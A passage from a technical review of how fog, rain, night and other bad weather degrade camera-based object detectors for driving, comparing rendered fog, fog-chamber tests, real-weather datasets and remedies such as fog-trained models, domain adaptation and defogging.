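Some of the missed vehicles were impossible to detect, because FogDrive labels vehicles up to 100 metres away and in the densest fog anything beyond 50 metres keeps less than 5% of its contrast. Even so, a copy of the detector trained on dense fog reached a recall of 59%, which suggests that most of the extra misses occurred because the original detector had not learned to recognise vehicles in such fog. As with Mohamed and Huang's rendered fog, this result probably overstates what training could achieve on a road.

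The labels also make the foggy precision look slightly better than it is. Panwar and colleagues checked them against the simulator's record of which pixels belong to vehicles, and found that the labels cover 99% of vehicles within about 40 metres but only 72% of those between roughly 70 and 100 metres. In clear air, a correct box on an unlabelled distant vehicle counts as a false alarm. Dense fog hides that vehicle, so the detector no longer draws the box and the false alarm disappears from the count.

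mAP fell without a sharp break, by 6 to 9 points for every 0.01 per metre added to the attenuation coefficient β. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) found a similar decline when it tested six detectors on photographs from KITTI, an older driving dataset, with fog rendered at visibilities from 750 down to 30 metres. It describes the effect of fog on detection as linear and the effect of rain as more chaotic. If the decline is gradual, a developer cannot set the limit of the ODD from the scores alone and must also decide how many misses are too many.

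Visibility is also a poor predictor of how much accuracy a detector loses from one test to another. At a visibility of 150 metres, Faster R-CNN lost 49% of its mAP on Foggy Cityscapes but only 21% on Mohamed and Huang's rendered Waymo images. In FogDrive, YOLOv8-m lost 19% at 165 metres. The distance of the objects probably explains part of the difference. In fog with a visibility of 150 metres, a car 50 metres away keeps 37% of its contrast, and a car 100 metres away keeps 14%. The three tests also used different cameras, classes and training sets, and nobody has separated these causes. Saying that a detector "works down to a visibility of 150 metres" therefore means little without the distance and type of the objects.

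FogDrive has no labelled pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so it gives no results for the people most endangered by missed detections. Panwar and colleagues also applied the daytime fog equation to night scenes, so headlights and street lamps lack the glow they would have in real fog. The researchers advise checking any result from the simulator against real measurements.

Recorded frames also can't show how a missed detection affects what happens next. A simulator can, by feeding the detector's output to the driving software, whose actions then change the camera images. The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) reports that Reway and colleagues built such a loop and found that the miss rate rose by up to 40% at night or in fog.

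### Checking rendered fog against real fog

Xie and colleagues built the SynFog dataset to include effects that the fog equation leaves out. Their software traces simulated light, including light from street lamps and headlights, as it scatters off fog droplets. It then applies a model of a real phone's lens, sensor and image processing, which adds realistic noise. SynFog has 500 street scenes, each with and without lamps, at visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres.

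To check the simulation, Xie and colleagues built a glass box 1.5 metres long and half a metre wide and high. They lined it with black cloth, mounted light bars at the sides of its front face and placed a standard chart of 24 colour patches inside. An ultrasonic atomiser filled the box with mist, two fans spread it evenly, and a laser measured its density. If the laser's power is P₀ in clear air and P after u metres of fog, then β = ln(P₀/P)/u. A beam that loses half its power over 1.5 metres gives a β of 0.46 per metre, or a visibility of 6.5 metres. Over such a short path, only very thick fog has much effect on an image.

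The researchers added fog until the chart disappeared, then took a photograph every second as the fog cleared. They also built a virtual copy of the box, with the same lights and camera, and rendered the chart at each measured density. As the fog thickened, the red, green and blue values in their simulation followed the same trends as those in the photographs, while the values from the standard fog equation did not.

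This is good evidence that the simulation handles lamps in the dark, but weaker evidence against the standard equation, which describes daylight and was not meant for a black box lit from the sides. The test also used a flat chart at close range and did not involve a detector.

Xie and colleagues ran a second, indirect check on real photographs. They trained defogging networks on rendered images from different datasets, used these networks to remove fog from real photographs, and then ran a YOLOv8 detector on the results. The first three rows below use the defogging network AECR-Net, and the last two use DehazeFormer. The scores are mAP on two collections of real foggy photographs.

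| Defogging network trained on | Foggy Zurich | Seeing Through Fog |
|---|---|---|
| SynFog | 71.5 | 55.5 |
| SynFog without sensor noise | 69.5 | 54.7 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 69.7 | 54.8 |
| SynFog | 69.7 | 55.3 |
| SynFog scenes with the standard equation | 59.7 | 55.3 |

More realistic rendering raised scores by ten points over the standard equation on Foggy Zurich but did not raise them on Seeing Through Fog. Leaving out the noise lowered scores by 2.0 and 0.8 points, respectively. SynFog's advantage over Foggy Cityscapes was also small, though it used 1,350 pairs of training images, compared with 8,925 for Foggy Cityscapes.

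These scores show how useful rendered fog is for training a defogging network, but a developer who tests a detector on rendered images needs to know whether it misses the same road users as it would in real fog of the same density. Finding out requires real fog of known density in a space large enough for a pedestrian.

### Camera tests in the CEREMA chamber

CEREMA, a French public agency for transport and the built environment, runs a fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand. Duthon, Colomb and Bernardin (2020) explain that CEREMA designed it because natural fog is random and no one can reproduce it. CEREMA describes the chamber as a covered track about 30 metres long, where tests can run in day or night conditions.

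Generators fill the chamber with one of two kinds of fog. The first imitates radiation fog, which forms when the ground cools on a still night, and has droplets with a mean diameter of 2 micrometres. The second imitates advection fog, which forms when moist air drifts over a cold surface, and has droplets with a mean diameter of 6 micrometres. A transmissometer measures what fraction of a light beam crosses a known length of fog. According to *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), the transmissometer covers visibilities from 5 to 1,000 metres and takes a reading every second, while a second instrument records droplet sizes once a minute. The operators use the transmissometer's readings to hold the fog at a chosen density, as *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) describes.

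Much of the published work from the chamber concerns lidar, but *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) reports tests of an ordinary camera on a car with its high beams on. The test scene included mannequins of a man, a woman and a child, traffic signs, a tyre and a second car. The researchers also moved three panels, reflecting 5%, 50% and 90% of the light, along the chamber and recorded how bright each appeared.

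As the fog thickened, the bright panel became darker, the dark panel became brighter and the middle one hardly changed, as the fog equation predicts. The loss of contrast was similar for small and large droplets, within the measurement error. This matters for rendering because the equation accounts for the fog's density but not its droplet size. The similarity is physically plausible, since both kinds of droplet are several times larger than the wavelength of visible light.

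The mannequins were harder to see than the equation would suggest. At a visibility of 30 to 40 metres, the camera image showed only highly reflective objects such as the construction sign, although the mannequins stood less than 30 metres away. By the equation, an object 25 metres away in such fog should keep about 12% of its contrast in daylight. The lighting probably explains the difference, because light from the car's headlights crosses the fog twice, out to the mannequin and back, and also lights up the droplets in front of the lens.

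The images were worse still when Bijelic and colleagues switched on an oncoming car's high beams, in thinner fog with a visibility of 50 to 60 metres. The fog scattered the light into large bright blobs, and nothing in front of the car or close to it was recognisable. The researchers call this a significant risk for pedestrians and cyclists. Foggy Cityscapes and FogDrive contain no such glare, so a good score on either is weak evidence of how well a model will perform near an oncoming car in fog at night.

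Bijelic and colleagues judged these images by eye and did not run a detector on them. *Baselines and a datasheet for the Cerema AWP dataset* (2018) describes an earlier CEREMA dataset of 51,302 images of pedestrians in the chamber, by day and by night, in good weather and in two strengths each of fog and rain. The dataset was made to test two detectors from before the era of deep learning, so its baselines are little guide to how current detectors perform.

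### Detector tests in the CARISSMA hall

Researchers in Germany ran a similar test on more recent detectors. CARISSMA, a vehicle-safety research centre in Ingolstadt, has an indoor hall with 1,260 square metres for fog tests, according to *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection with Automotive Radar* (2024). Visibility in its densest fog is 6 metres. For *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset* (2025), Fadl, Schön and colleagues placed a pedestrian dummy, a car and a ball at ten distances from 5 to 50 metres. For each distance, they filled the hall with fog until visibility dropped to about 8 metres, then recorded for about ten minutes while it rose to 100 metres. The recordings produced 29,404 images in total.

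Fadl and colleagues tested two detectors on a sample of these images, at distances from 10 to 50 metres and visibilities of about 10, 30 and 100 metres. The detectors were YOLO11x, a large one-stage model, and DETR, which uses a transformer. Both had been trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and boxes with a score below 0.5 were discarded. The table shows the reported scores for the dummy.

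| Condition | Distance | YOLO11x | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 50 m | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| fog, visibility 100 m | 20 m | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| fog, visibility 30 m | 10 m | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| fog, visibility 10 m | 10 m | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Fadl and colleagues report that scores dropped noticeably beyond 30 metres, and that YOLO11x failed to detect the dummy at longer distances in low visibility and heavy rain. DETR performed better, particularly in heavy rain. They suggest that this may be because its transformer uses the whole image, but the two detectors differ in many other ways.

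Both detectors' high scores in the last row are surprising, because at a distance equal to the visibility the dummy should keep only 5% of its contrast. A person 10 metres away fills a large part of the image, so the network can combine faint evidence from thousands of pixels. The fog between camera and dummy may also have been thinner than the reading suggested, since the instrument measures visibility at only one spot. Fadl and colleagues found that fog moved about as it touched the cold floor and walls, so they advise averaging over at least 30 seconds. If the true visibility was 15 metres, the dummy kept 14% of its contrast.

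A more serious weakness is that Fadl and colleagues report only confidence scores. A score describes a box that the detector kept, so the scores do not show how many frames had no box. Because each network has its own scale, DETR's 0.97 against YOLO11x's 0.72 in dry air does not mean that DETR is right more often. The test used one dummy and did not count misses or false alarms, so it cannot give a miss rate. The recordings would allow a fuller evaluation, which Fadl and colleagues acknowledge needs more measures.

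### What a fog chamber can stand in for

In a fog chamber, the droplets, camera noise and glare are real, and the objects stay the same while the fog changes, but the fog never repeats exactly. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection with Automotive Radar* treats reproducibility as more important than the difference between artificial and natural fog. *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, a study of the CEREMA chamber, points out that laboratories must measure repeatability and uncertainty before they can use chamber tests for certification. It uses a pedestrian detector as its measure, both in the chamber's fog and in a computer model of the same fog.

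The scenes are also much simpler than a street. The objects stand still, so the tests cannot show whether a tracker would pick up a pedestrian whom the detector finds in only some frames. The background is the inside of a hall, without sky or traffic, and Fadl and colleagues add that there is no wind or dust. A detector trained on outdoor images may score differently in a hall even in clear air, so the dry recordings are essential for comparison.

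The chamber's length is the hardest limit to overcome. A car at 50 km/h needs roughly 27 metres to stop, assuming a one-second reaction and firm braking on a dry road, which just fits into the CEREMA chamber. At 100 km/h it needs about 79 metres, more than either test covered. Thicker fog only partly makes up for the missing distance. A pedestrian 30 metres away at a visibility of 50 metres has the same contrast as one 60 metres away at a visibility of 100 metres. But in images from the 100-degree camera described earlier, the nearer pedestrian is 30 pixels high and the farther one only 15, so detection is easier in the chamber.

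## Tests on real driving images recorded in bad weather

Photographs taken on real roads avoid the limits of a fog chamber because they show natural fog, moving traffic and pedestrians at any distance. However, researchers cannot choose the thickness of the fog and usually do not know it. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) says that real-world datasets typically lack visibility annotations, which makes them unsuitable for controlled evaluation, so it uses fog rendered at visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 metres.

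### Four collections of bad-weather images

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) collected the images in *ACDC* by driving around Switzerland for several days with a GoPro camera, mostly in towns. They recorded fog, rain, snow and darkness separately, kept only the stretches where the condition was intense, and picked about 1,000 images of each. They also drove every route in clear daytime weather and used GPS to match each of the selected images with a clear one from nearly the same spot.

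Annotators assigned the pixels of each bad-weather image to 19 classes, which took 3.3 hours per image on average. They first labelled what they could identify in the image alone, then used the matching clear image and the surrounding video to fill in more. They left any pixels that were still unclear unlabelled. The clear image, taken on a separate drive, helps to identify a kerb or a building, but not a pedestrian who was there on only one of the drives. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) used software to turn ACDC's pixel labels for traffic lights and signs into boxes.

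The other three collections consist largely or entirely of images that other people had taken. For *DAWN*, Kenk and Hassaballah (2020) searched Google and Bing for terms such as "foggy", "sandstorm" and "motorway" and selected 1,000 images by hand. Of the 7,845 boxes drawn around objects in these images, 82% mark cars and only 6%, about 480, mark people. RTTS is part of a benchmark for software that removes haze from photographs, which Li, Ren and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Benchmarking Single Image Dehazing and Beyond*. It contains 4,322 images from the web (*Unsupervised Single Image Dehazing Using Dark Channel Prior Loss*, 2018), mostly of traffic and driving scenes (*Improved Techniques for Learning to Dehaze and Beyond*, 2018).

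*XWOD* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) presents the largest of the four collections. Its images come from public archives, video platforms and donated dashcam footage, and they cover conditions that earlier collections lacked, such as floods and wildfires.

| Collection | Images | Conditions | Origin | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 4,006 | fog, night, rain, snow | Switzerland | pixels, 19 classes |
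| DAWN | 1,000 | fog, rain, snow, sandstorm | web, several countries | boxes, 6 classes |
| RTTS | 4,322 | haze | web, China | boxes, 5 classes |
| XWOD | 10,010 | rain, snow, fog, haze or dust, flood, tornado, wildfire | Asia, North America, Europe | boxes, 6 classes |

None of the four comes with measured visibility. For photographs from a search engine, nobody could add it afterwards except as an estimate.

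### Five detectors trained in clear weather

Mahin and colleagues, who found in a source-only test that recall for people fell from 55% to 45% in fog, tested five detectors in all: one small and two medium-sized YOLO models, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based DETR. They trained each detector on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K to find cars, buses, trucks and people, and tested it on 3,563 other clear BDD100K images and on ACDC. The table gives mAP out of 100 at an intersection-over-union threshold of 0.5. Some scores are calculated from the results for each class.

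| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 60.8 | 42.5 | 46.1 | 25.6 |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 66.9 | 50.5 | 51.4 | 31.6 |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 68.8 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 31.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 60.0 | 45.2 | 47.0 | 27.8 |
| DETR | 28.0 | 27.1 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 10.4 |

Mahin and colleagues report that mAP fell by 0 to 3% in fog, 19 to 35% in rain, 16 to 24% in snow and 50 to 63% at night. Their formula counts every gain as a drop of zero, so the fog range does not show that three detectors scored higher in fog than in clear weather, Faster R-CNN by 7%. The researchers conclude that poor light is the main limit on these detectors.

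For people, the result in fog was worse. Average precision for people fell by 9 to 13% in all five detectors. The scores for YOLO11m show how the average hid this:

| Class | Clear | Fog | Night | Objects in fog images | Objects in night images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 83.1 | 82.6 | 65.2 | 2,134 | 2,000 |
| Bus | 62.3 | 69.3 | 13.9 | 23 | 57 |
| Truck | 63.4 | 65.9 | 5.7 | 401 | 22 |
| Person | 63.9 | 57.3 | 41.8 | 238 | 829 |

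mAP gives the four classes equal weight, regardless of how many objects each has. In fog, a gain of 7.0 points on 23 buses therefore outweighed a loss of 6.5 points on 238 people. Without buses, the average falls by 2 to 5% for the YOLO models and by 11% for DETR. Faster R-CNN still gains because it did much better on trucks in the fog images.

The gain on buses could easily be due to chance. Faster R-CNN found 17 of the 23 buses in fog, a recall of 74%. With so few buses, the true recall could plausibly be between about 54% and 87%, which includes its clear-weather recall of 58%. The loss for people is harder to attribute to chance. YOLO11m's recall fell by 10 points, about three times the standard error for 238 people, although people in the same image are not independent cases. All five detectors lost accuracy, but they were tested on the same 238 people, so their results are not five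 independent pieces of evidence.

Averaging over classes also makes the night results look worse. Only 22 trucks appear in the night images, and YOLO11m's score for them fell from 63.4 to 5.7. For cars and people alone, average precision at night fell by 27 to 39%, depending on the detector, which is still a much larger loss than in fog. YOLO11m found only 36% of the people at night.

Mahin and colleagues also trained each detector only once, so small differences between detectors may not recur. They gave every detector the same learning rate and number of training passes, which may explain why DETR did so badly even in clear weather. Their table lists 1,661 rainy images, although the 2021 description of ACDC gives only 1,000. They also found that calibration was much better in the YOLO models than in the other two detectors.

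### Why fog did so little harm in this test

In the controlled experiments, detectors trained on clear-weather images lost 19% to 49% of their mAP in rendered fog with a visibility of about 150 metres. Mahin and colleagues found almost no overall loss in real fog. The buses explain part of this difference, but four of the five detectors lost at most 1% on cars, of which there were more than 2,000.

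The loss on ACDC's fog images may be small because most of the fog was thin. A car 30 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast at a visibility of 300 metres, 55% at 150 metres and 17% at 50 metres. Mohamed and Huang regard fog with a visibility above 300 metres as mild haze that standard cameras can manage. Sakaridis and colleagues kept only fog that they considered intense, but its visibility could have been 300 metres or 80.

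Their experiments also tested semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. After training on clear-weather images, a network called HRNet scored 80.4 out of 100 on the clear images of Cityscapes but only 38.4 on ACDC's foggy images. The camera and the places also differed between the two datasets, so the lower score does not by itself rule out thin fog. The next table shows how another network, DeepLabv3+, scored on ACDC's foggy images after training on different data.

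| Training images | Score in ACDC fog |
|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clear | 45.7 |
| ACDC, night | 58.5 |
| ACDC, snow | 59.2 |
| ACDC, rain | 65.2 |
| ACDC, fog | 68.7 |

Training on ACDC's fog images raised the segmentation score by 23 points. Training on its rain images brought 85% of that gain, even though Sakaridis and colleagues recorded each condition separately, and training on its night images, which look nothing like fog, brought more than half. The night and fog images share a country, camera model and labelling method, so much of the loss in segmentation probably came from the change of dataset rather than from fog. Training on any difficult images may also make a network more robust in general, and rain reduces contrast as fog does. These results therefore don't show how dense ACDC's fog is.

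The change of dataset also affects the detection study, because Mahin and colleagues compared foggy Swiss roads with clear American ones. New places and a new camera would normally make detection harder, but simpler scenes could make it easier. By their counts, the clear test images contain an average of 11.1 cars and 1.2 people, and the foggy ones 4.4 cars and 0.5 people. With fewer road users in view, fewer hide one another, which might offset some of the harm done by fog.

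ACDC's rain, snow and night images also have only four to five cars each, so fog alone does not explain the sparse traffic. But the foggy images have two to three times as many trucks per image as the rainy and snowy ones, and fewer than half as many people. Perhaps more of the foggy images show open roads outside towns. Mahin and colleagues used BDD100K as their only clear-weather baseline. ACDC's clear images of the same routes would allow a much fairer comparison if someone labelled the road users in them.

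Labelling is another likely cause, because tests in rendered fog count hidden road users as misses, while tests on real photographs mostly leave them out. Suppose fog hides four of ten pedestrians and the detector finds five of the other six. Its recall is 50% if all ten are labelled and 83% if only the visible six are. Chen and colleagues' labelling rules for XWOD explicitly exclude heavily obscured silhouettes. ACDC's annotators could use video from before and after each image, so they probably recovered some hidden road users, but nobody has counted how many are still missing.

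Fog hides distant objects first, so those that remain in the labels tend to be nearer, larger and easier to detect. The low number of people per foggy image is consistent with this, but a rural route could also explain it. Object size may also explain why accuracy fell more for people than for cars. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+ separately for each condition, its score for people was 53.5 in fog and between 67.4 and 78.2 in the other three conditions. Its score for cars was 83.8 in fog and at most 90.4 elsewhere. They suggest that scores for people, riders and bicycles are lowest in fog because lost contrast combines with the low resolution of small, distant objects, but they did not measure distances to test this.

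Of the possible explanations for the near-zero loss on ACDC, published results confirm only that small classes distort the average. Thin fog, nearer objects, easier scenes and missing labels are also plausible, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Separating their effects would require recordings of the same roads in clear air and in fog, with an instrument measuring visibility and another sensor recording where the road users are. Until such recordings exist, controlled experiments are better evidence of how fog of a given density affects a detector. The ACDC result does not show that detectors work as well in fog as in clear air, least of all at detecting people.

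### Floods, wildfires and other rare hazards

Results for fog are very different on XWOD. Chen and colleagues trained YOLO11m on images of all seven conditions and tested it on separate images of the same conditions, so this is not a source-only test. The model scored 53.8 overall at an intersection-over-union threshold of 0.5.

| Condition | Images in XWOD | mAP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
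| Tornado | 1,164 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 57.7 |
| Heavy rain | 665 | 60.5 | 61.7 | 61.9 |
| Flood | 5,151 | 42.9 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| Snow | 1,203 | 38.5 | 69.8 | 32.2 |
| Haze, sand or dust | 560 | 29.9 | 38.8 | 35.1 |
| Fog | 306 | 23.5 | 66.1 | 21.9 |
| Wildfire | 961 | 17.9 | 60.6 | 15.4 |

In wildfire scenes the detector found fewer than one in six road users on average across the classes, although most of the boxes it kept were correct. Chen and colleagues think that smoke, like fog, removes the contrast between objects and their background. XWOD has more images of wildfire than of heavy rain, and the average box in a wildfire scene covers 5.9% of the image, nearly twice the average for the whole collection, so neither a shortage of images nor small objects explains the misses. Their explanation fits the pattern of many misses and few false alarms that Panwar and colleagues found in simulated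 fog, but XWOD has no clear images of the same scenes to check it against.

The result for fog is weaker evidence. XWOD's 306 foggy images contain only about 4 bicycles and 9 motorcycles, and about a fifth of the collection is in the test set, so a single bicycle could determine up to a sixth of the score. The detector was also trained on only about 190 foggy images.

Flood scenes make up half the collection, but recall on them was only 44%. They contain far more pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles than the other scenes, so the types of road user may affect recall as much as the water does. XWOD also has no labels for water, so a detector could find every car and person in a flooded street without showing whether the road is passable. The high score for tornadoes also needs careful interpretation, because Chen and colleagues used scenes in which the tornado is visible, and a funnel on the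 horizon may do little to obscure nearby traffic.

YOLOv8m trained on XWOD alone also did well on other collections, scoring 63.0 on RTTS and 59.9 on DAWN, against published baselines of 40.4 and 32.8. Chen and colleagues caution that the baselines used different models, training data and test methods, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of their images. They also propose a stricter test, in which a detector is trained on six conditions and tested on the seventh, but the results above come from training on all seven.

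### Whether better detectors are also more robust

In the study by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m had both the highest clear-weather score and the highest average on ACDC. But the ranking of other detectors changed with the conditions. Faster R-CNN scored 4 points below YOLOv8n in clear weather and beat it in rain, in snow and at night.

Mahin and colleagues rank detectors by dividing the average ACDC score by the clear-weather score. Faster R-CNN ranks first with 0.80, ahead of YOLO11m with 0.75, but this ratio can favour a detector with a lower clear-weather score. YOLO11m has the higher average on ACDC, 50.9 against 45.0.

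Mao and colleagues use a different measure, called effective robustness. It is the difference between a detector's score on unusual images and the score one would predict from its result on ordinary photographs. COCO-O, their collection of unusual images, has six categories: weather, paintings, cartoons, sketches, tattoos and handmade objects. With their fitted slope of 0.45, the formula is:

effective robustness = mAP on COCO-O − 0.45 × mAP on COCO

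A Faster R-CNN that scores 37.4 on COCO is predicted to score 16.8 on COCO-O. It scored 16.4, so its effective robustness is about −0.4. Mao and colleagues then replaced one part of this detector at a time. Its backbone computes features from the image, its neck combines features of different scales, and its head produces the boxes.

| Detector | COCO | COCO-O, all categories | COCO-O, weather | Effective robustness |
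|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, basic version | 37.4 | 16.4 | 25.1 | −0.4 |
| with NAS-FPN neck | 38.0 | 15.1 | 23.8 | −2.0 |
| with Cascade head | 40.3 | 18.2 | 27.8 | 0.0 |
| with ResNet-101 backbone | 39.4 | 19.1 | 30.3 | +1.4 |
| with PVTv2-B2 backbone | 45.6 | 24.9 | 37.8 | +4.3 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 17.1 | 30.0 | −1.8 |

Detectors that scored better on ordinary photographs usually also scored better in bad weather, but there were exceptions. The NAS-FPN neck improved scores on ordinary photographs but lowered them in bad weather. The larger ResNet-101 backbone did better in bad weather than the Cascade head, even though it did worse on ordinary photographs. Training for longer improved the COCO score without making detectors more robust. Training a Faster R-CNN with stylised images lowered its COCO score by 0.7 points and raised its COCO-O score by 4. A developer who compares detectors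 only in clear weather could therefore choose one that does worse than the alternatives in bad weather.

Effective robustness combines all six categories, so it can mislead someone interested only in weather. DETR scores poorly on it, and Mao and colleagues conclude that detection transformers are especially vulnerable to distribution shift. In the weather category, however, DETR lost 29% of its COCO score, less than the 33% lost by the basic Faster R-CNN. DETR is weak mainly in the other categories, such as sketches and cartoons. These results therefore give little support to the ACDC study's finding that DETR performed worst in bad weather, which may have been due to how it was trained.

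Mao and colleagues warn that the large pretrained models, which have the highest effective robustness, may have seen similar unusual images during training. Such exposure would benefit a carmaker, but the possibility makes a high COCO-O score weak evidence that a model can cope with conditions that are new to it. COCO-O also contains web photographs of 80 kinds of object, from dogs to televisions, so its weather scores do not predict how well a detector would perform on a road.

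On XWOD, newer and larger models did not consistently score higher. The best version of YOLOv8, from 2023, scored 54.7 and the best version of YOLO26 scored 54.0. Chen and colleagues suggest that varied data matters more than model size. But they trained all models on the same 6,206 images, which may be too few for a large model to use its capacity.

### What recorded images leave out

The results above come from single images, but a car's camera sees a pedestrian in many frames. If YOLO11m finds 45% of people in each foggy frame, and its misses are independent from frame to frame, it will find 99.7% of them at least once in ten frames, which ACDC's camera recorded in a third of a second. If it misses the same people every time, 55% are still undetected after ten frames. The true figure is probably between these extremes, because neighbouring frames are very similar but the pedestrian looks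 larger as the car approaches. ACDC's labelled images can't be used to measure it, since Sakaridis and colleagues spaced them at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart, but labels for every frame of their videos could.

The collections also cannot show how often a car would meet such conditions, so a miss rate on any of them is not a rate per kilometre driven. Kenk and Hassaballah searched for severe weather, Sakaridis and colleagues kept the worst stretches of their drives, and half of XWOD consists of floods because flood pictures are easy to find. Larger recordings with more sensors allow tests of sensor fusion, but they too cannot be changed once recorded. Ulm University's *Welcome to the DENSE datasets* describes one of these, Seeing Through Fog, which has 12,000 road samples.

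The main limitation of these tests is that a recording stays the same whatever the vehicle would have done. A vehicle in fog might slow down, brake for an object that only its radar detected, hand control to the driver or refuse to start the trip. At 30 km/h it needs roughly 13 metres to stop on a dry road, about half the distance it needs at 50 km/h. A detector that misses pedestrians beyond 20 metres could therefore be adequate in a car that slows down and dangerous in one that does not, but its score on recorded images would be the same in both cases.

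## Experiments on remedies: training, adaptation and other sensors

Better training, adaptation and image processing can help a detector find road users only if they left some trace in the camera image. If they left none, the car needs to use another sensor or drive more slowly.

### Training on rendered fog of several densities

The most direct remedy is to put fog into the training images. Mohamed and Huang's fog-trained detectors recovered about three quarters of the performance lost in rendered fog but did no better than clear-trained ones in real fog. Chaar and Weidl (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, tried much denser fog. They rendered fog into 8,100 training images and 4,800 test images from the Waymo dataset, with visibilities of about 100, 50, 33 and 25 metres. They trained one copy of YOLOv12m, a one-stage detector,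 on clear images and one on images at each fog density, then tested every copy in every condition. The table gives mAP out of 100 at an intersection-over-union threshold of 0.5.

| Training images | Tested in clear air | 100 m | 50 m | 33 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 42.4 | 33.8 | 25.5 | 18.8 | 14.1 |
| 100 m fog | 40.7 | 39.7 | 35.8 | 31.1 | 26.7 |
| 50 m fog | 37.7 | 38.1 | 35.8 | 32.7 | 29.3 |
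| 33 m fog | 33.6 | 35.7 | 34.7 | 32.4 | 29.5 |
| 25 m fog | 26.8 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 28.2 | 26.5 |

In the thickest fog, the copy trained in clear air kept a third of its clear-air score, and its recall was only 7.6%. Training in that fog raised recall to 23.2%, the result Chaar and Weidl emphasise, but training in slightly thinner fog, at 33 metres, raised it to 25.4%.

The best copy for each density recovered 69% of the lost mAP at 100 metres, 61% at 50, 59% at 33 and 54% at 25. These shares are lower than Mohamed and Huang's, as expected in fog that erases more of the image.

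Training on the thickest fog gave poor results in every condition. The test covers objects up to 100 metres away, but at a visibility of 25 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps only 0.25% of its contrast. If the training labels also extend to 100 metres, the software penalises the network for missing objects that are invisible in the image, and the network can reduce that penalty only by guessing where they are. Removing those objects' labels might therefore help, but Chaar and Weidl did not test this.

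Chaar and Weidl conclude that a car should carry several specialised detectors, and suggest that three would do, trained on clear air, 100-metre fog and 50-metre fog. Their results support this only weakly. A car that always picked the best of the five copies for each condition would average 36.0 over all five, and one that always used the 100-metre copy would average 34.8. To gain those 1.2 points, the car would have to judge the fog's density correctly. If it mistakenly used the clear-trained copy in 50-metre fog, it would lose 10 points. Chaar and Weidl also did not train a single detector on a mixture of all five conditions, the obvious alternative. The same software made the fog for training and testing, so these gains too may not carry over to real fog.

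### Making clear and foggy images look alike to the detector

Feature alignment trains the network to compute similar features for clear and foggy images, an approach motivated by the adaptation bound. The foggy images can be real or rendered and don't need labels, which makes them much cheaper than labelled ones.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild*, were the first to build this into a modern detector. They added a small classifier that receives the detector's features and must decide whether they come from a clear or a foggy image. Its errors give a measure of the difference between the two sets of features:

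d = 2 (1 − min [error on clear + error on foggy])

The minimum is over all the classifiers the researchers allow. The value of d is 2 if the best classifier never errs and 0 if it can only guess, because its two error rates then add up to 1.

Training adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce its errors. The software reverses the sign of the correction as it passes from the classifier back into the detector, so the detector's weights move towards features that the classifier cannot tell apart. The detector must also find the labelled objects in clear images, which stops it from making all features identical. One classifier works on every position of the feature grid and another on the features inside each candidate box, and an extra loss term keeps their outputs consistent. Developers can delete both classifiers after training, so the method adds no computation in the car.

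Chen and colleagues trained on labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled Foggy Cityscapes images. Without alignment, Faster R-CNN scored 18.8 in the rendered fog. Aligning only the grid features raised the score to 25.7, aligning only the boxes raised it to 26.3, and the full method raised it to 27.6. Average precision rose from 17.8 to 25.0 for people and from 27.1 to 40.5 for cars. Four years later, a version of the method in *Domain Adaptive Object Detection for Autonomous Driving under Foggy Weather* (2022) scored 40.2 on the same kind of test.

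Part of these gains comes from better general training rather than adaptation to fog. *Align and Distill* (2024) points out that researchers often also trained their adapted detectors with techniques that the baselines lacked, such as randomly altering the training images and averaging the network's weights over time. Adding these techniques to an unadapted detector raised its average precision on Foggy Cityscapes by 7.2 points, still without training on any foggy images. That is nearly as much as the 8.8 points by which the 2018 method beat its baseline. The two experiments used different detectors, so subtracting one gain from the other would not isolate the effect of alignment, but comparisons with a poorly trained baseline overstate that effect.

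Foggy Cityscapes is also an unusually easy case for feature alignment. Its foggy images show the same streets as the clear ones, so fog is the only difference the network has to remove. Real foggy recordings tend to contain fewer pedestrians. Forcing their features to match those of busy streets in clear weather could make an empty foggy road resemble one with people on it, or the reverse.

Adapting a camera detector to bad weather brought no benefit in one test on real fog. In *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) trained a detector on clear-weather images and adapted it with two published methods, one that aligns features and one that converts clear training images into the style of bad weather. In dense fog, the unadapted detector had an average precision of 78.3 for cars of moderate difficulty. The adapted ones scored 78.1 and 77.0, even though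 they had trained on unlabelled images from the test conditions. However, the unadapted detector performed no worse in fog than in clear weather, so adaptation had little to recover. Bijelic and colleagues add that even unlabelled images of thick fog are scarce, because it occurs during only about 0.01% of typical driving in North America.

### Removing the fog before detection

Another approach leaves the detector alone and cleans its input. If software knew the brightness A of the fog and the transmission t at each pixel, it could solve the fog equation for the clear-air image:

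J(x) = A + (I(x) − A) / t(x)

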